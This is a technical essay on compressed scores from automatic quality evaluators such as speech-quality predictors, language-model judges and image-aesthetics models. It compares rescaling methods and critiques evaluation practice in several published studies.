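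This rescaling brings the calibration slope to 1, removes any offset, and gives the smallest squared error that any straight line can reach. The halved evaluator has a slope of 2, so its 3.5 becomes a 4. The evaluator stretched to the SD of the ratings has a slope of 0.6, so the same method narrows its scores. The method needs little data. With 50 rated clips, chance errors in the fitted line raise the expected squared error from 0.64 to about 0.67, still below the halved evaluator's 0.73.

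Spread matching, also known as z-score matching, gives the scores the mean and SD of the human ratings:

new score = mean rating + (SD of ratings / SD of scores) × (score − mean score)

Like the SD ratio, the formula ignores which items got which scores.

Quantile matching replaces each score with the rating at the same percentile, so the new scores have the same distribution as the ratings. In the running example, the 90th percentile is 3.77 for the scores and 4.28 for the ratings, so a 3.77 becomes a 4.28. With bell-shaped distributions this is the same as spread matching, but with skewed ones it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Quantile matching needs more ratings than the other methods, because with 50 rated clips the top 2% of the new scale depends on a single clip.

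The fourth method forces the response slope to 1:

new score = mean rating + (score − mean score) / response slope

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* builds this requirement into the fitting of a linear regression. It minimizes squared error over the weights that give a response slope of exactly 1 and the correct mean. For a linear model with an intercept, the resulting predictions are the ordinary least-squares predictions stretched around their mean by a factor of 1/R², so a developer can get the same result by rescaling after training.

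### What a wider range costs

If the scores already have a calibration slope of 1, their errors are uncorrelated with the scores. Stretching the scores therefore adds a separate amount to the squared error:

squared error = smallest error + (stretch − 1)² × variance of the calibrated scores

If the ratings have a variance of 1 and correlate with the scores at r, calibrated scores have a variance of r² and a mean squared error of 1 − r². Stretching them by 1/r matches the SD of the ratings but raises the error by (1 − r)², to 2(1 − r). That is 2 / (1 + r) times the calibrated error, the same factor that applies to the CCC loss. Stretching the calibrated scores by 1/r² instead makes the response slope 1 and multiplies their error by 1/r².

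| What the scores match | Stretch | SD of scores | Error against ratings | Error against true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope of 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| SD of true quality | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| SD of the ratings | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Response slope of 1 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| Nothing (always 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Rescaling to a response slope of 1 produces the same scores as Balanced MSE. Whenever the correlation is below 0.71, these scores have a larger error than giving every clip a 3. About 23% of them fall outside the 1-to-5 scale. Setting those scores to the nearest end of the scale reduces the error, but then the response slope is no longer 1, and more than a tenth of all clips tie at 5.

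The simulations in the outcome-calibration paper agree with the formula. When ordinary regression had a response slope of 0.335, forcing the slope to 1 raised the squared error from 0.99 to 3.01, about twice the error from always predicting the mean. When the slope was 0.835, the error rose only from 0.246 to 0.295. The method therefore adds little error for accurate evaluators, which have little compression to correct.

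### Matching true quality instead of the ratings

Constrained Bayes estimation, a statistical method, also matches the spread of the scores to a target, but the target is the spread of the true values. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) traces it to work by Thomas Louis in 1984 and Malay Ghosh in 1992. When a health agency estimates disease rates for many districts, for example, the raw rates vary too much because small districts have noisy figures, while estimates that minimise squared error vary too little. Constrained Bayes estimation looks for the estimates with the smallest expected error among those with the right variance. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) takes the same approach to this problem in survey statistics.

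In the running example, the constrained estimates are the calibrated scores stretched by

√(1 + remaining variance / variance of scores) = √(1 + 0.28 / 0.36) = 1.33

where the remaining variance is the uncertainty about a clip's true quality once its score is known. The new SD is 0.8, that of true quality. If developers match the SD of the ratings instead, they stretch the scores to include the listeners' noise. That costs 0.16 in squared error against true quality, compared with 0.04 for the constrained estimates. To find the right target, they can subtract the raters' error variance from the variance of the ratings, as for PRMSE.

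*Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the idea to the whole distribution, again targeting the distribution of the true values rather than that of the noisy observations.

Ghosh's *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (1992) gives the main reason for wanting such estimates. Often the aim is a set of estimates whose histogram resembles the population's, for instance to identify which members lie above a cut-off. In the running example, the constrained scores put the right share of clips above 4. But rescaling doesn't improve the selection, because a cut-off of 3.75 on the original scores picks the same clips.

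### Right for each score or right for each rating

The calibrated scores match the average rating at each score, so clips scored 4 have an average rating of 4. But clips rated 4 have an average score of only 3.36. If the scores are rescaled to make the response slope 1, clips rated 4 have an average score of 4, but clips scored 4 have an average rating of only 3.36. No rescaling can give an imperfect evaluator both properties.

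To prove this, write S for a clip's score and Y for its rating. Suppose that for every value of S, the clips with that score have an average rating of S. Then within each such group, the average of S × Y is S × S, so over all clips

average of S × Y = average of S²

Now suppose as well that for every value of Y, the clips with that rating have an average score of Y. The same step gives

average of S × Y = average of Y²

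The mean squared error between the scores S and the ratings Y is the average of S², minus twice the average of S × Y, plus the average of Y². All three averages are equal, so the error is zero and every score equals its rating. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or a linear relationship, and it also holds if Y is true quality.

When the clips given a particular score have that score as their average rating, the score is useful to anyone who has to act on it, such as a company deciding whether to release a clip. The score also matches the clips' average true quality, because the listeners' errors average out across them.

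Being right on average at each level of true quality matters more to the people being scored. A pupil whose essay deserves a 5 may object that such essays get about 4.1 on average, even if every 4.1 is a fair summary of the evidence. An exam board could remove this bias by dividing each score's distance from the mean by the slope of the scores against true quality. That slope is the response slope against noisy ratings divided by the reliability, 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56. Individual marks would become less accurate, with a squared error of 0.50 against true quality, the same as when fully correcting for noisy inputs. Dividing by the response slope of 0.36 instead would overshoot, and essays that deserve a 4 would average 4.56.

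### Comparing groups of items

Researchers also use predictions in place of measurements to study what affects an outcome, which is the main use that *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* addresses. Suppose a new microphone improves true quality by 0.5 points and affects the evaluator's scores only through quality. The scores will then rise by only 0.28 points on average. Multiplying by 1.78, the stretch based on true quality, recovers the 0.5. The stretch based on ratings overestimates the improvement at 0.78, because the paper's proof assumes that the microphone is related to the score only through the observed rating, and this assumption fails when ratings are noisy.

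The correction can also create an error where there was none. If the evaluator can detect from the audio which microphone was used, and its training data included ratings for both, training on squared error will already have fitted the correct average for each. The average scores then differ by the correct 0.5, and stretching them by 1.78 would widen the gap to 0.89.

The paper tests its method on simulated data in which the true effect is 0.5. Ordinary predictions gave estimates between 0.002 and 0.013, while the corrected ones averaged between 0.26 and 0.66 across the eight settings. But the ordinary estimates are far smaller than the paper's formula implies for useful predictors, and are what one would expect if the predictors were unrelated to the outcome. With 2 predictors and 200 data points, chance alone gives an R² of about 0.01, and multiplying that by the true effect of 0.5 gives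 the reported estimate of 0.005. The simulation, as described, draws the outcome and the predictors separately, which fits this explanation.

The corrected predictions recovered the effect on average only because the correction used the outcomes of the same data points. Individual estimates were almost useless, with a standard deviation between 0.6 and 3.3. On new data, predictions from such a model would be unrelated to the outcome, whatever their slope in training.

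### A warning from brain-age prediction

Brain researchers have corrected this kind of compression for years. They train models to predict people's age from brain scans and treat the gap between predicted and actual age as a sign of brain health. The models make young people look too old and old people too young. de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, examine a common correction. It fits a line that predicts the model's output from actual age, with slope α and intercept β, and then computes

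corrected prediction = prediction + actual age − (α × actual age + β)

The formula adds each person's actual age to the prediction. This is reasonable when researchers know everyone's age and want to compare the gap between predicted and actual age in patients and healthy people without age skewing the comparison. But the result is a misleading measure of how well the model predicts age.

On scans of about 37,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the correction raised the correlation between predicted and actual age from 0.728 to 0.898 and reduced the typical error from 5.2 to 3.7 years. Fitting the line on one half of the sample and correcting the other half gave the same 0.898, because the formula still used the actual age of everyone it corrected. de Lange and colleagues then deliberately weakened the models by shuffling the ages of up to 75% of people. The correction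 improved the worst models most, because their predictions clustered around the sample's middle age.

In the running example, applying the same formula with ratings in place of ages would raise the original evaluator's correlation with the ratings from 0.60 to 0.90, and the halved evaluator's to 0.97. A model that scores every clip 3 would reach 1.00, because its "corrected" scores would be the ratings themselves.

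This formula requires each clip's rating, so nobody can apply it to new clips, but it could inflate the accuracy reported on a test set. The four rescalings above need only the score of each new item, so they avoid the problem if the developer fits them on one set of items and tests them on another.

The practice continues in brain research. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* (Kabenova, Zhulduzbayev and colleagues, 2026) studied 179 people aged 7 to 20, and its abstract reports only an "age-bias-corrected" prediction error of 1.41 years. The uncorrected error would better measure how well the scans predict age.

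### Spread matching in NaiAD and TECCI

In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used spread matching to label a dataset of 58,999 answers that contain advertisements. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, the effectiveness of the advertisement and how likely a user was to click on it. Six people rated 684 of the answers. The researchers first corrected the model's scores with regressions or decision trees fitted to the human ratings. They argued that minimising squared error had pulled extreme scores toward the middle, so they then rescaled the scores to match the mean and SD of the human ratings and clipped the results to the scale.

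They judged the corrections by Wasserstein distance, which sorts the scores and the ratings separately and averages the gaps between values of equal rank. The distance fell for all four qualities, from 0.89 to 0.14 for coherence and from 0.37 to 0.29 for clicks. But it compares only the two histograms, so shuffling the corrected scores among the answers would leave it unchanged.

For clicks, the decision tree explained about 33% of the variance in the human ratings. If its scores were calibrated, their correlation with the ratings was 0.57, and rescaling them to match the ratings' SD would raise the squared error by about 27%. The ratings' SD also includes rater noise, and it is right for the whole dataset only if the 684 rated answers have the same mix of quality as the rest.

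Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TECCI*, had a stronger reason to match the human scale because they used a fixed cut-off. They tested five image-editing models on 7,550 tasks, and an edit passed only if it averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 on each of three criteria. Five people rated each edit for 1,315 of the tasks, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash scored each edit five times for the full set. Before applying the cut-off, the researchers rescaled the model's scores on each criterion to match the mean and SD of the human ratings.

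Gemini still passed 13 to 20 percentage points more edits for following instructions than people did, depending on the editing model. The two pass rates come from different sets of tasks, but the rated tasks were mostly a random sample, so this probably explains little of the gap. A likelier cause is that the mean and SD don't determine how many scores exceed 4.5 when scores pile up near the top. Quantile matching would have brought the pass rates closer.

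Matching the spread across all edits also did not restore the differences between editing models. For the best four models, people's overall pass rates ranged from 16.7% to 22.3%, while Gemini's ranged only from 18.6% to 19.8%. The paper reports that Gemini matched the human verdict 74.7% of the time. If the verdict is whether an edit passed all three criteria, always answering "fail" would have matched about 83% of the time, because people passed only 17% of the edits.

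### Refitting a judge to human ratings

*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that minimises squared error instead. It leaves the language-model judge unchanged and predicts the human rating from the judge's score and its written reasoning, which the judge's own network converts into a list of numbers. Because the method also uses the reasoning, it can change the order of the items, which simple rescaling cannot.

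The method was tested on two open models: Prometheus 7B, which was trained for judging, and Llama 8B, a general-purpose model. The training data were 859 summaries rated from 1 to 7 and 2,030 HelpSteer2 answers rated for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

| Judge and task | Squared error before | After | Rank correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.315 | 0.292 |
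| Llama 8B, summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.212 | 0.176 |
| Prometheus, helpfulness | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.152 | 0.244 |
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.186 | 0.243 |

On summaries, the squared error fell by more than 40% but the ranking got slightly worse, so the improvement came entirely from better-scaled scores. On helpfulness, the ranking improved too, presumably because the reasoning contained information that was missing from the judge's score.

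The refitted judges are still weak. If their scores are calibrated, their correlations with the ratings imply that always predicting the average rating would give a squared error of about 2.9 on summaries and 1.5 on helpfulness. The refitted judges' errors were only 5 to 10% lower than that, and all four original judges did worse than always predicting the average. Sahoo and colleagues list score compression among the known faults of language-model judges, but calibrated scores that correlate this weakly with the ratings should be compressed, with an SD only about a quarter to a third of the ratings' SD.

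Their comparison also included Llama 70B without refitting, which had a squared error of 5.14 on summaries but the highest correlation of any judge, 0.448. Fitting a straight line to its scores would reduce the error to about 2.3, lower than any method they tested. A developer who chose a judge by raw squared error would have rejected the one that ordered the summaries best.

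## Checking that wider scores carry more information

Adding random noise widens an evaluator's scores. The running example's scores have an SD of 0.6. If a developer adds unrelated noise with an SD of 0.8, the variances sum to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00, so the new SD is 1.0, matching the human ratings. The covariance with the ratings stays at 0.36, so the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.36. The table compares these scores with the originals and with the version stretched to the same SD.

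| | Original | Stretched | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average score of clips rated 5 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 3.72 |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Pairs of clips in the rated order | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Mean squared error | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

If the distributions are bell-shaped, the noisy scores have the same histogram as the ratings, so they pass any check based on histograms or the SD ratio. In practice, overfitting has a similar effect to adding noise, and so does sampling one answer from a language model instead of averaging over its probabilities.

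### Held-out items and raters

The test needs items the evaluator has not trained on, preferably from new sources, because clips from the same synthesiser resemble one another. It also needs new raters, or the evaluator may get credit for learning one panel's habits. In the first VoiceMOS Challenge, a 2022 contest in predicting listeners' ratings, the organisers kept some speakers, synthesisers and listeners out of the training data. The best team's rank correlation was 0.939, but ratings for unseen speakers and synthesisers were harder to predict, as Huang, Fu and colleagues report in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024).

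Even that test was fairly easy, because the training and test ratings came from the same listening test. In 2023 the organisers used new listening tests, and teams had to submit their predictions before anyone knew the ratings. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025) reports that no team did well in all three parts of the contest with one model trained on the same data.

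### The linear baseline

Before crediting a remedy with more than a change of scale, a developer should use spread matching to give the old evaluator's scores the same mean and SD as the new one's. This baseline has the new spread but only the old information. Since the two sets of scores now have the same mean and SD, their squared errors differ only through their correlations with the ratings:

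baseline's error − new evaluator's error = 2 × SD of scores × SD of ratings × (new correlation − old correlation)

For the noisy scores this is 2 × (0.36 − 0.60) = −0.48, so they are worse than the baseline. Comparing against the baseline can also show that a remedy helps even when it increases the squared error. Suppose a new loss raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.65 and the SD to 1.0. The squared error goes from 0.64 to 0.70, but this is still lower than the baseline's 0.80.

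An evaluator's error can fall sharply while its ranking barely changes. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Baba, Nakata and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech evaluator that receives, along with each clip, a label for the listening test whose ratings it should imitate. Baba and colleagues had it score 46 good synthesisers twice, first with the label of a test that covered all levels of quality and then with the label of a test that covered only the better half. The squared error fell from 0.465 to 0.044, but the rank correlation only rose from 0.919 to 0.921. The ordinary correlation hardly changed either, so a linear rescaling of the first scores would have achieved nearly all of the gain.

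### Correctly ordered pairs, by size of the human gap

Discriminative power is easiest to see in pairs. For two clips with different human ratings, the developer checks whether the evaluator puts them in the same order, and reports the share of correct pairs separately for small and large gaps. In the running example that share is

Φ(response slope × gap / (√2 × SD of scores among clips with the same rating))

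| Gap between human ratings | Original or stretched | Noise added | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 53% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 61% | 83% |
| 2.0 | 86% | 71% | 97% |

Stretching the scores would not change this table. The ratings are unreliable at the smallest gaps, so more raters per clip would help more there than extra pairs.

Evaluators that score in whole numbers often produce ties, and how those ties are handled can determine which evaluator looks best. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied this for translation in *Ties Matter*. Experts gave both translations the same score in up to 53% of pairs, mostly because neither contained an error. Sorting one evaluator's scores into a few coarse buckets raised its reported rank correlation by a large margin, because it removed the hard sentences from the test. If every translation of a sentence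 gets the same score, the correlation for that sentence is undefined, and the usual procedure leaves it out of the average.

Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a tie as correct when people also tied:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

Counting only exact ties would penalise evaluators with finely graded scores, which hardly ever tie. The method therefore treats two scores as tied when the gap between them is below a threshold, set for each evaluator at the value that gives the highest accuracy. The threshold scales with the scores, so rescaling them cannot change the result. This makes the measure well suited to testing remedies for compression. The developer should choose the threshold on one set of items and test it on another. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) uses the same method for answers from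 language models, where human ratings also tie often.

### Tests restricted to close items

Correlation over the full range of quality depends heavily on the easy cases, so a developer should also measure it within narrow bands, where it will be much lower. Among the running example's clips with ratings between 3.5 and 4.5, the evaluator's correlation with the ratings is 0.20. It is 0.11 with noise added, and even a perfect evaluator would reach only 0.35. These figures can be compared with those of other evaluators on the same band, but not with the full-range 0.60. The developer should ideally choose the band with one set of ratings and test with another. Otherwise, a clip can enter the band because of a lucky rating, and the same rating then counts again in the test.

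One part of the VoiceMOS Challenge 2024 worked this way. The organisers reused the best 46 and the best 23 of the 187 speech sources from Cooper and Yamagishi's study of range-equalising bias, along with the fresh ratings from listeners who heard only those groups. The table shows rank correlations with these ratings. The last two rows come from Baba and colleagues.

| | Best 46 | Best 23 |
|---|---|---|
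| Organisers' baseline | 0.745 | 0.609 |
| Team T05 (Baba and colleagues) | 0.940 | 0.788 |
| Team T06 | 0.943 | 0.952 |
| UTMOS, winner in 2022 | 0.615 | 0.367 |
| Original human ratings | 0.679 | 0.702 |

The same baseline model had scored 0.921 in 2022 on sources of all qualities. The model accounts for only part of the drop since then, because the ratings it learned from agree with the new ones at about 0.7.

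Baba and colleagues improved on this with better data. They ran their own listening test on the better half of the sources and added SOMOS, which covers newer synthesisers. In a later version of their system, leaving out SOMOS reduced the rank correlation for the best 46 from 0.919 to 0.669, and leaving out their own test reduced it to 0.718. Rescaling could not have produced these gains.

T06 combined a network's prediction with the ratings of similar clips in its training data. The team says it used only the original ratings. Its 0.952 is therefore remarkable, because its ranking agreed with the new listeners far better than those ratings did. But with 23 sources, some of its lead over T05 may be luck, since the two were level on the best 46 sources.

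### Intervals for items and raters

With 300 clips, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.52 to 0.67, so many claimed improvements are too small to detect. It is better to compute an interval for the difference in correlation between the new evaluator and the linear baseline on the same clips. This interval is usually narrower because the same rating noise affects both correlations.

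To compute the interval, the developer draws clips at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, draws listeners in the same way, and recomputes the human averages and the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the clips come from only a few synthesisers, the developer should draw whole synthesisers instead of single clips, because otherwise the interval would not apply to new synthesisers. The number of listeners also matters. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a reanalysis of a 2013 listening test in which the significant differences between synthesisers became stable only at 30 listeners.

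Pairwise comparisons can make a result look more precise than it is, because each clip appears in several pairs. In *MIRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an audio language model, MusicFlamingo, to judge whether generated music met a list of requirements. Scores based on the probability the model gave to "yes" for each requirement matched the experts' ordering on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 72.8% when the model wrote a rating from 1 to 5. They left out pairs that the experts tied and counted the model's own ties as wrong. The difference is ten pairs out of 147, and the 147 pairs come from 100 clips made for 25 requests. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the pairs as independent, and a confidence interval should resample the requests.

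### Aes3D: choosing an evaluator by its histogram

In *Aes3D*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared three existing image evaluators as sources of beauty scores for 278 three-dimensional scenes, using photographs of each scene. ArtiMuse, the language model with a token for each score from 0 to 100, spread its scores widely, while NIMA and another network, TANet, placed most scenes in a narrow band. Xu and colleagues chose ArtiMuse, arguing that its broader range reflects greater sensitivity to beauty and gives a stronger training signal.

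The histograms show only that the three evaluators spread their scores over different amounts of the scale. Stretching NIMA's scores would give them ArtiMuse's SD without changing their order.

ArtiMuse gave each scene an overall score and eight separate scores for qualities such as composition and originality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average of the eight has a standard deviation of 0.133, compared with 0.092 for the overall score. The average's spread is 45% wider, but it correlates with the overall score at 0.992, so the extra width adds almost no information.

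The difference in width also makes a later comparison misleading. Xu and colleagues trained their own network on each version of the labels and report a typical error of 0.110 for the wider labels and 0.101 for the narrower ones, which they count in favour of the narrower labels. Divided by the SD of the labels, the errors are 0.83 and 1.10. Always predicting the mean would give about 1, so the network trained on the narrower labels was probably no better than a constant by this measure, although its scores correlated 0.54 with the labels.

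Human ratings give ArtiMuse some support. Five volunteers rated all 278 scenes from 0 to 10, and the average of ArtiMuse's eight scores correlated 0.80 with their 1,390 individual ratings. The volunteers' reported agreement implies a rank correlation of about 0.59 between two of them, so even a perfect measure of their shared taste would correlate only about 0.77 with individual ratings (somewhat more after allowing for ties). ArtiMuse is therefore close to that limit, and neither rival could correlate much better with these ratings.

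But Xu and colleagues report no comparison of NIMA or TANet with the volunteers, so either might do as well as ArtiMuse. Both models did poorly on computer-rendered views of the scenes, but the reference scores in that test came from ArtiMuse. ArtiMuse's own scores for the rendered views had a correlation of only 0.22 with those references.

The missing comparison would take little work, since the scores and the human ratings already exist. Xu and colleagues could compute each evaluator's rank correlation with the volunteers' averages and how often it orders pairs of scenes correctly at different gaps in average rating. They could then resample scenes and volunteers to get confidence intervals for the differences between evaluators. To test fine distinctions, they could ask new raters to choose between scenes with similar average ratings, shown side by side. If ArtiMuse predicted those choices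 better than NIMA with its scores stretched, that would establish that it distinguishes similar scenes better.

### Testing the decision itself

The last step is to test the scores in their intended use, such as setting a release cut-off, choosing the best answer, or training another model. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (September 2026) tests whether researchers can use predicted ratings to decide which of two systems for cleaning up speech recordings is better.

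For each pair of systems, the researchers averaged the difference in human ratings over the same recordings. If the average difference was larger than 0.125 points, the higher-rated system won. Otherwise the pair was a tie. They did the same with the predicted ratings. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs for which the human and predicted results agree, averaged over 1,000 resamplings of the recordings. They tested six public evaluators on two datasets, CHiME-7 UDASE with five systems and URGENT24 with 23.

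| Evaluator | CHiME-7: rank correlation | CHiME-7: preference accuracy | URGENT24: rank correlation | URGENT24: preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVERSA-Ext | 0.900 | 62.0% | 0.938 | 76.8% |
| SCOREQ | 0.900 | 65.7% | 0.926 | 73.6% |
| Distill-MOS | 0.700 | 49.4% | 0.755 | 73.1% |
| UTMOS | 0.200 | 9.4% | 0.902 | 72.8% |
| NISQA | 0.200 | 40.9% | 0.702 | 67.1% |
| DNSMOS | −0.100 | 30.8% | 0.556 | 52.9% |

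Even the best evaluator on URGENT24 is wrong on about 23% of pairs, despite a rank correlation of 0.938. Distill-MOS and UTMOS have very different correlations there but almost the same preference accuracy. The CHiME-7 figures are rough because five systems form only ten pairs. SCOREQ's interval runs from 50% to 70%.

Most errors on URGENT24 involved ties. Depending on the evaluator, 0% to 7.6% of verdicts reversed the winner and loser, and 20.8% to 40.4% confused a tie with a win or loss. Most evaluators reported a difference where listeners heard none more often than they missed one that listeners heard. For NISQA, these errors made up 20.6% and 4.0% of verdicts, respectively.

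These errors depend partly on scale, because the researchers applied the same threshold of 0.125 to human and predicted ratings. Halving an evaluator's scores would turn some of its wins into ties without losing information. UTMOS's 9.4% on CHiME-7 must be largely an effect of the threshold, because its rank correlation of 0.2 among five systems means that it put five or six of the ten pairs in the right order, yet only about one verdict agreed with the human ratings. Setting a separate threshold for each evaluator, as Deutsch and colleagues do, would show how much rescaling could reduce the error.

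Combining evaluators helped only sometimes. Averaging all six raised the preference accuracy on URGENT24 to 79.8%, but on CHiME-7 it gave 40.8%, far below the best single evaluator. Majority voting among all six gave 70.4% on URGENT24 and 42.5% on CHiME-7. The best combinations, which averaged two or three evaluators, reached 83.1% and 80.6%. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers found the combinations by trying every one on the test data.

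They also trained five of the evaluators further on small sets of rated recordings, 300 for CHiME-7 and 1,000 for URGENT24. In one condition, these recordings could include systems and speakers from the test set. In the other, the training and test sets had no speakers in common, and the only system they shared was the unprocessed audio, which was counted as a system.

| Evaluator | CHiME-7: before | Familiar | New | URGENT24: before | Familiar | New |
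|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVERSA-Ext | 62.0% | 96.7% | 81.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| SCOREQ | 65.7% | 98.2% | 85.9% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Distill-MOS | 49.4% | 98.8% | 44.2% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| UTMOS | 9.4% | 87.7% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| NISQA | 40.9% | 85.7% | 40.3% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

Distill-MOS went from 49.4% to 98.8% on familiar CHiME-7 systems but fell to 44.2% on new ones. A developer who tested it only on familiar systems would have concluded that further training had solved the problem. SCOREQ kept most of its gain on new systems in both datasets, so some of what it learned carries over. The researchers attribute the smaller gains on URGENT24 to its larger number of systems and wider range of damage to the recordings.
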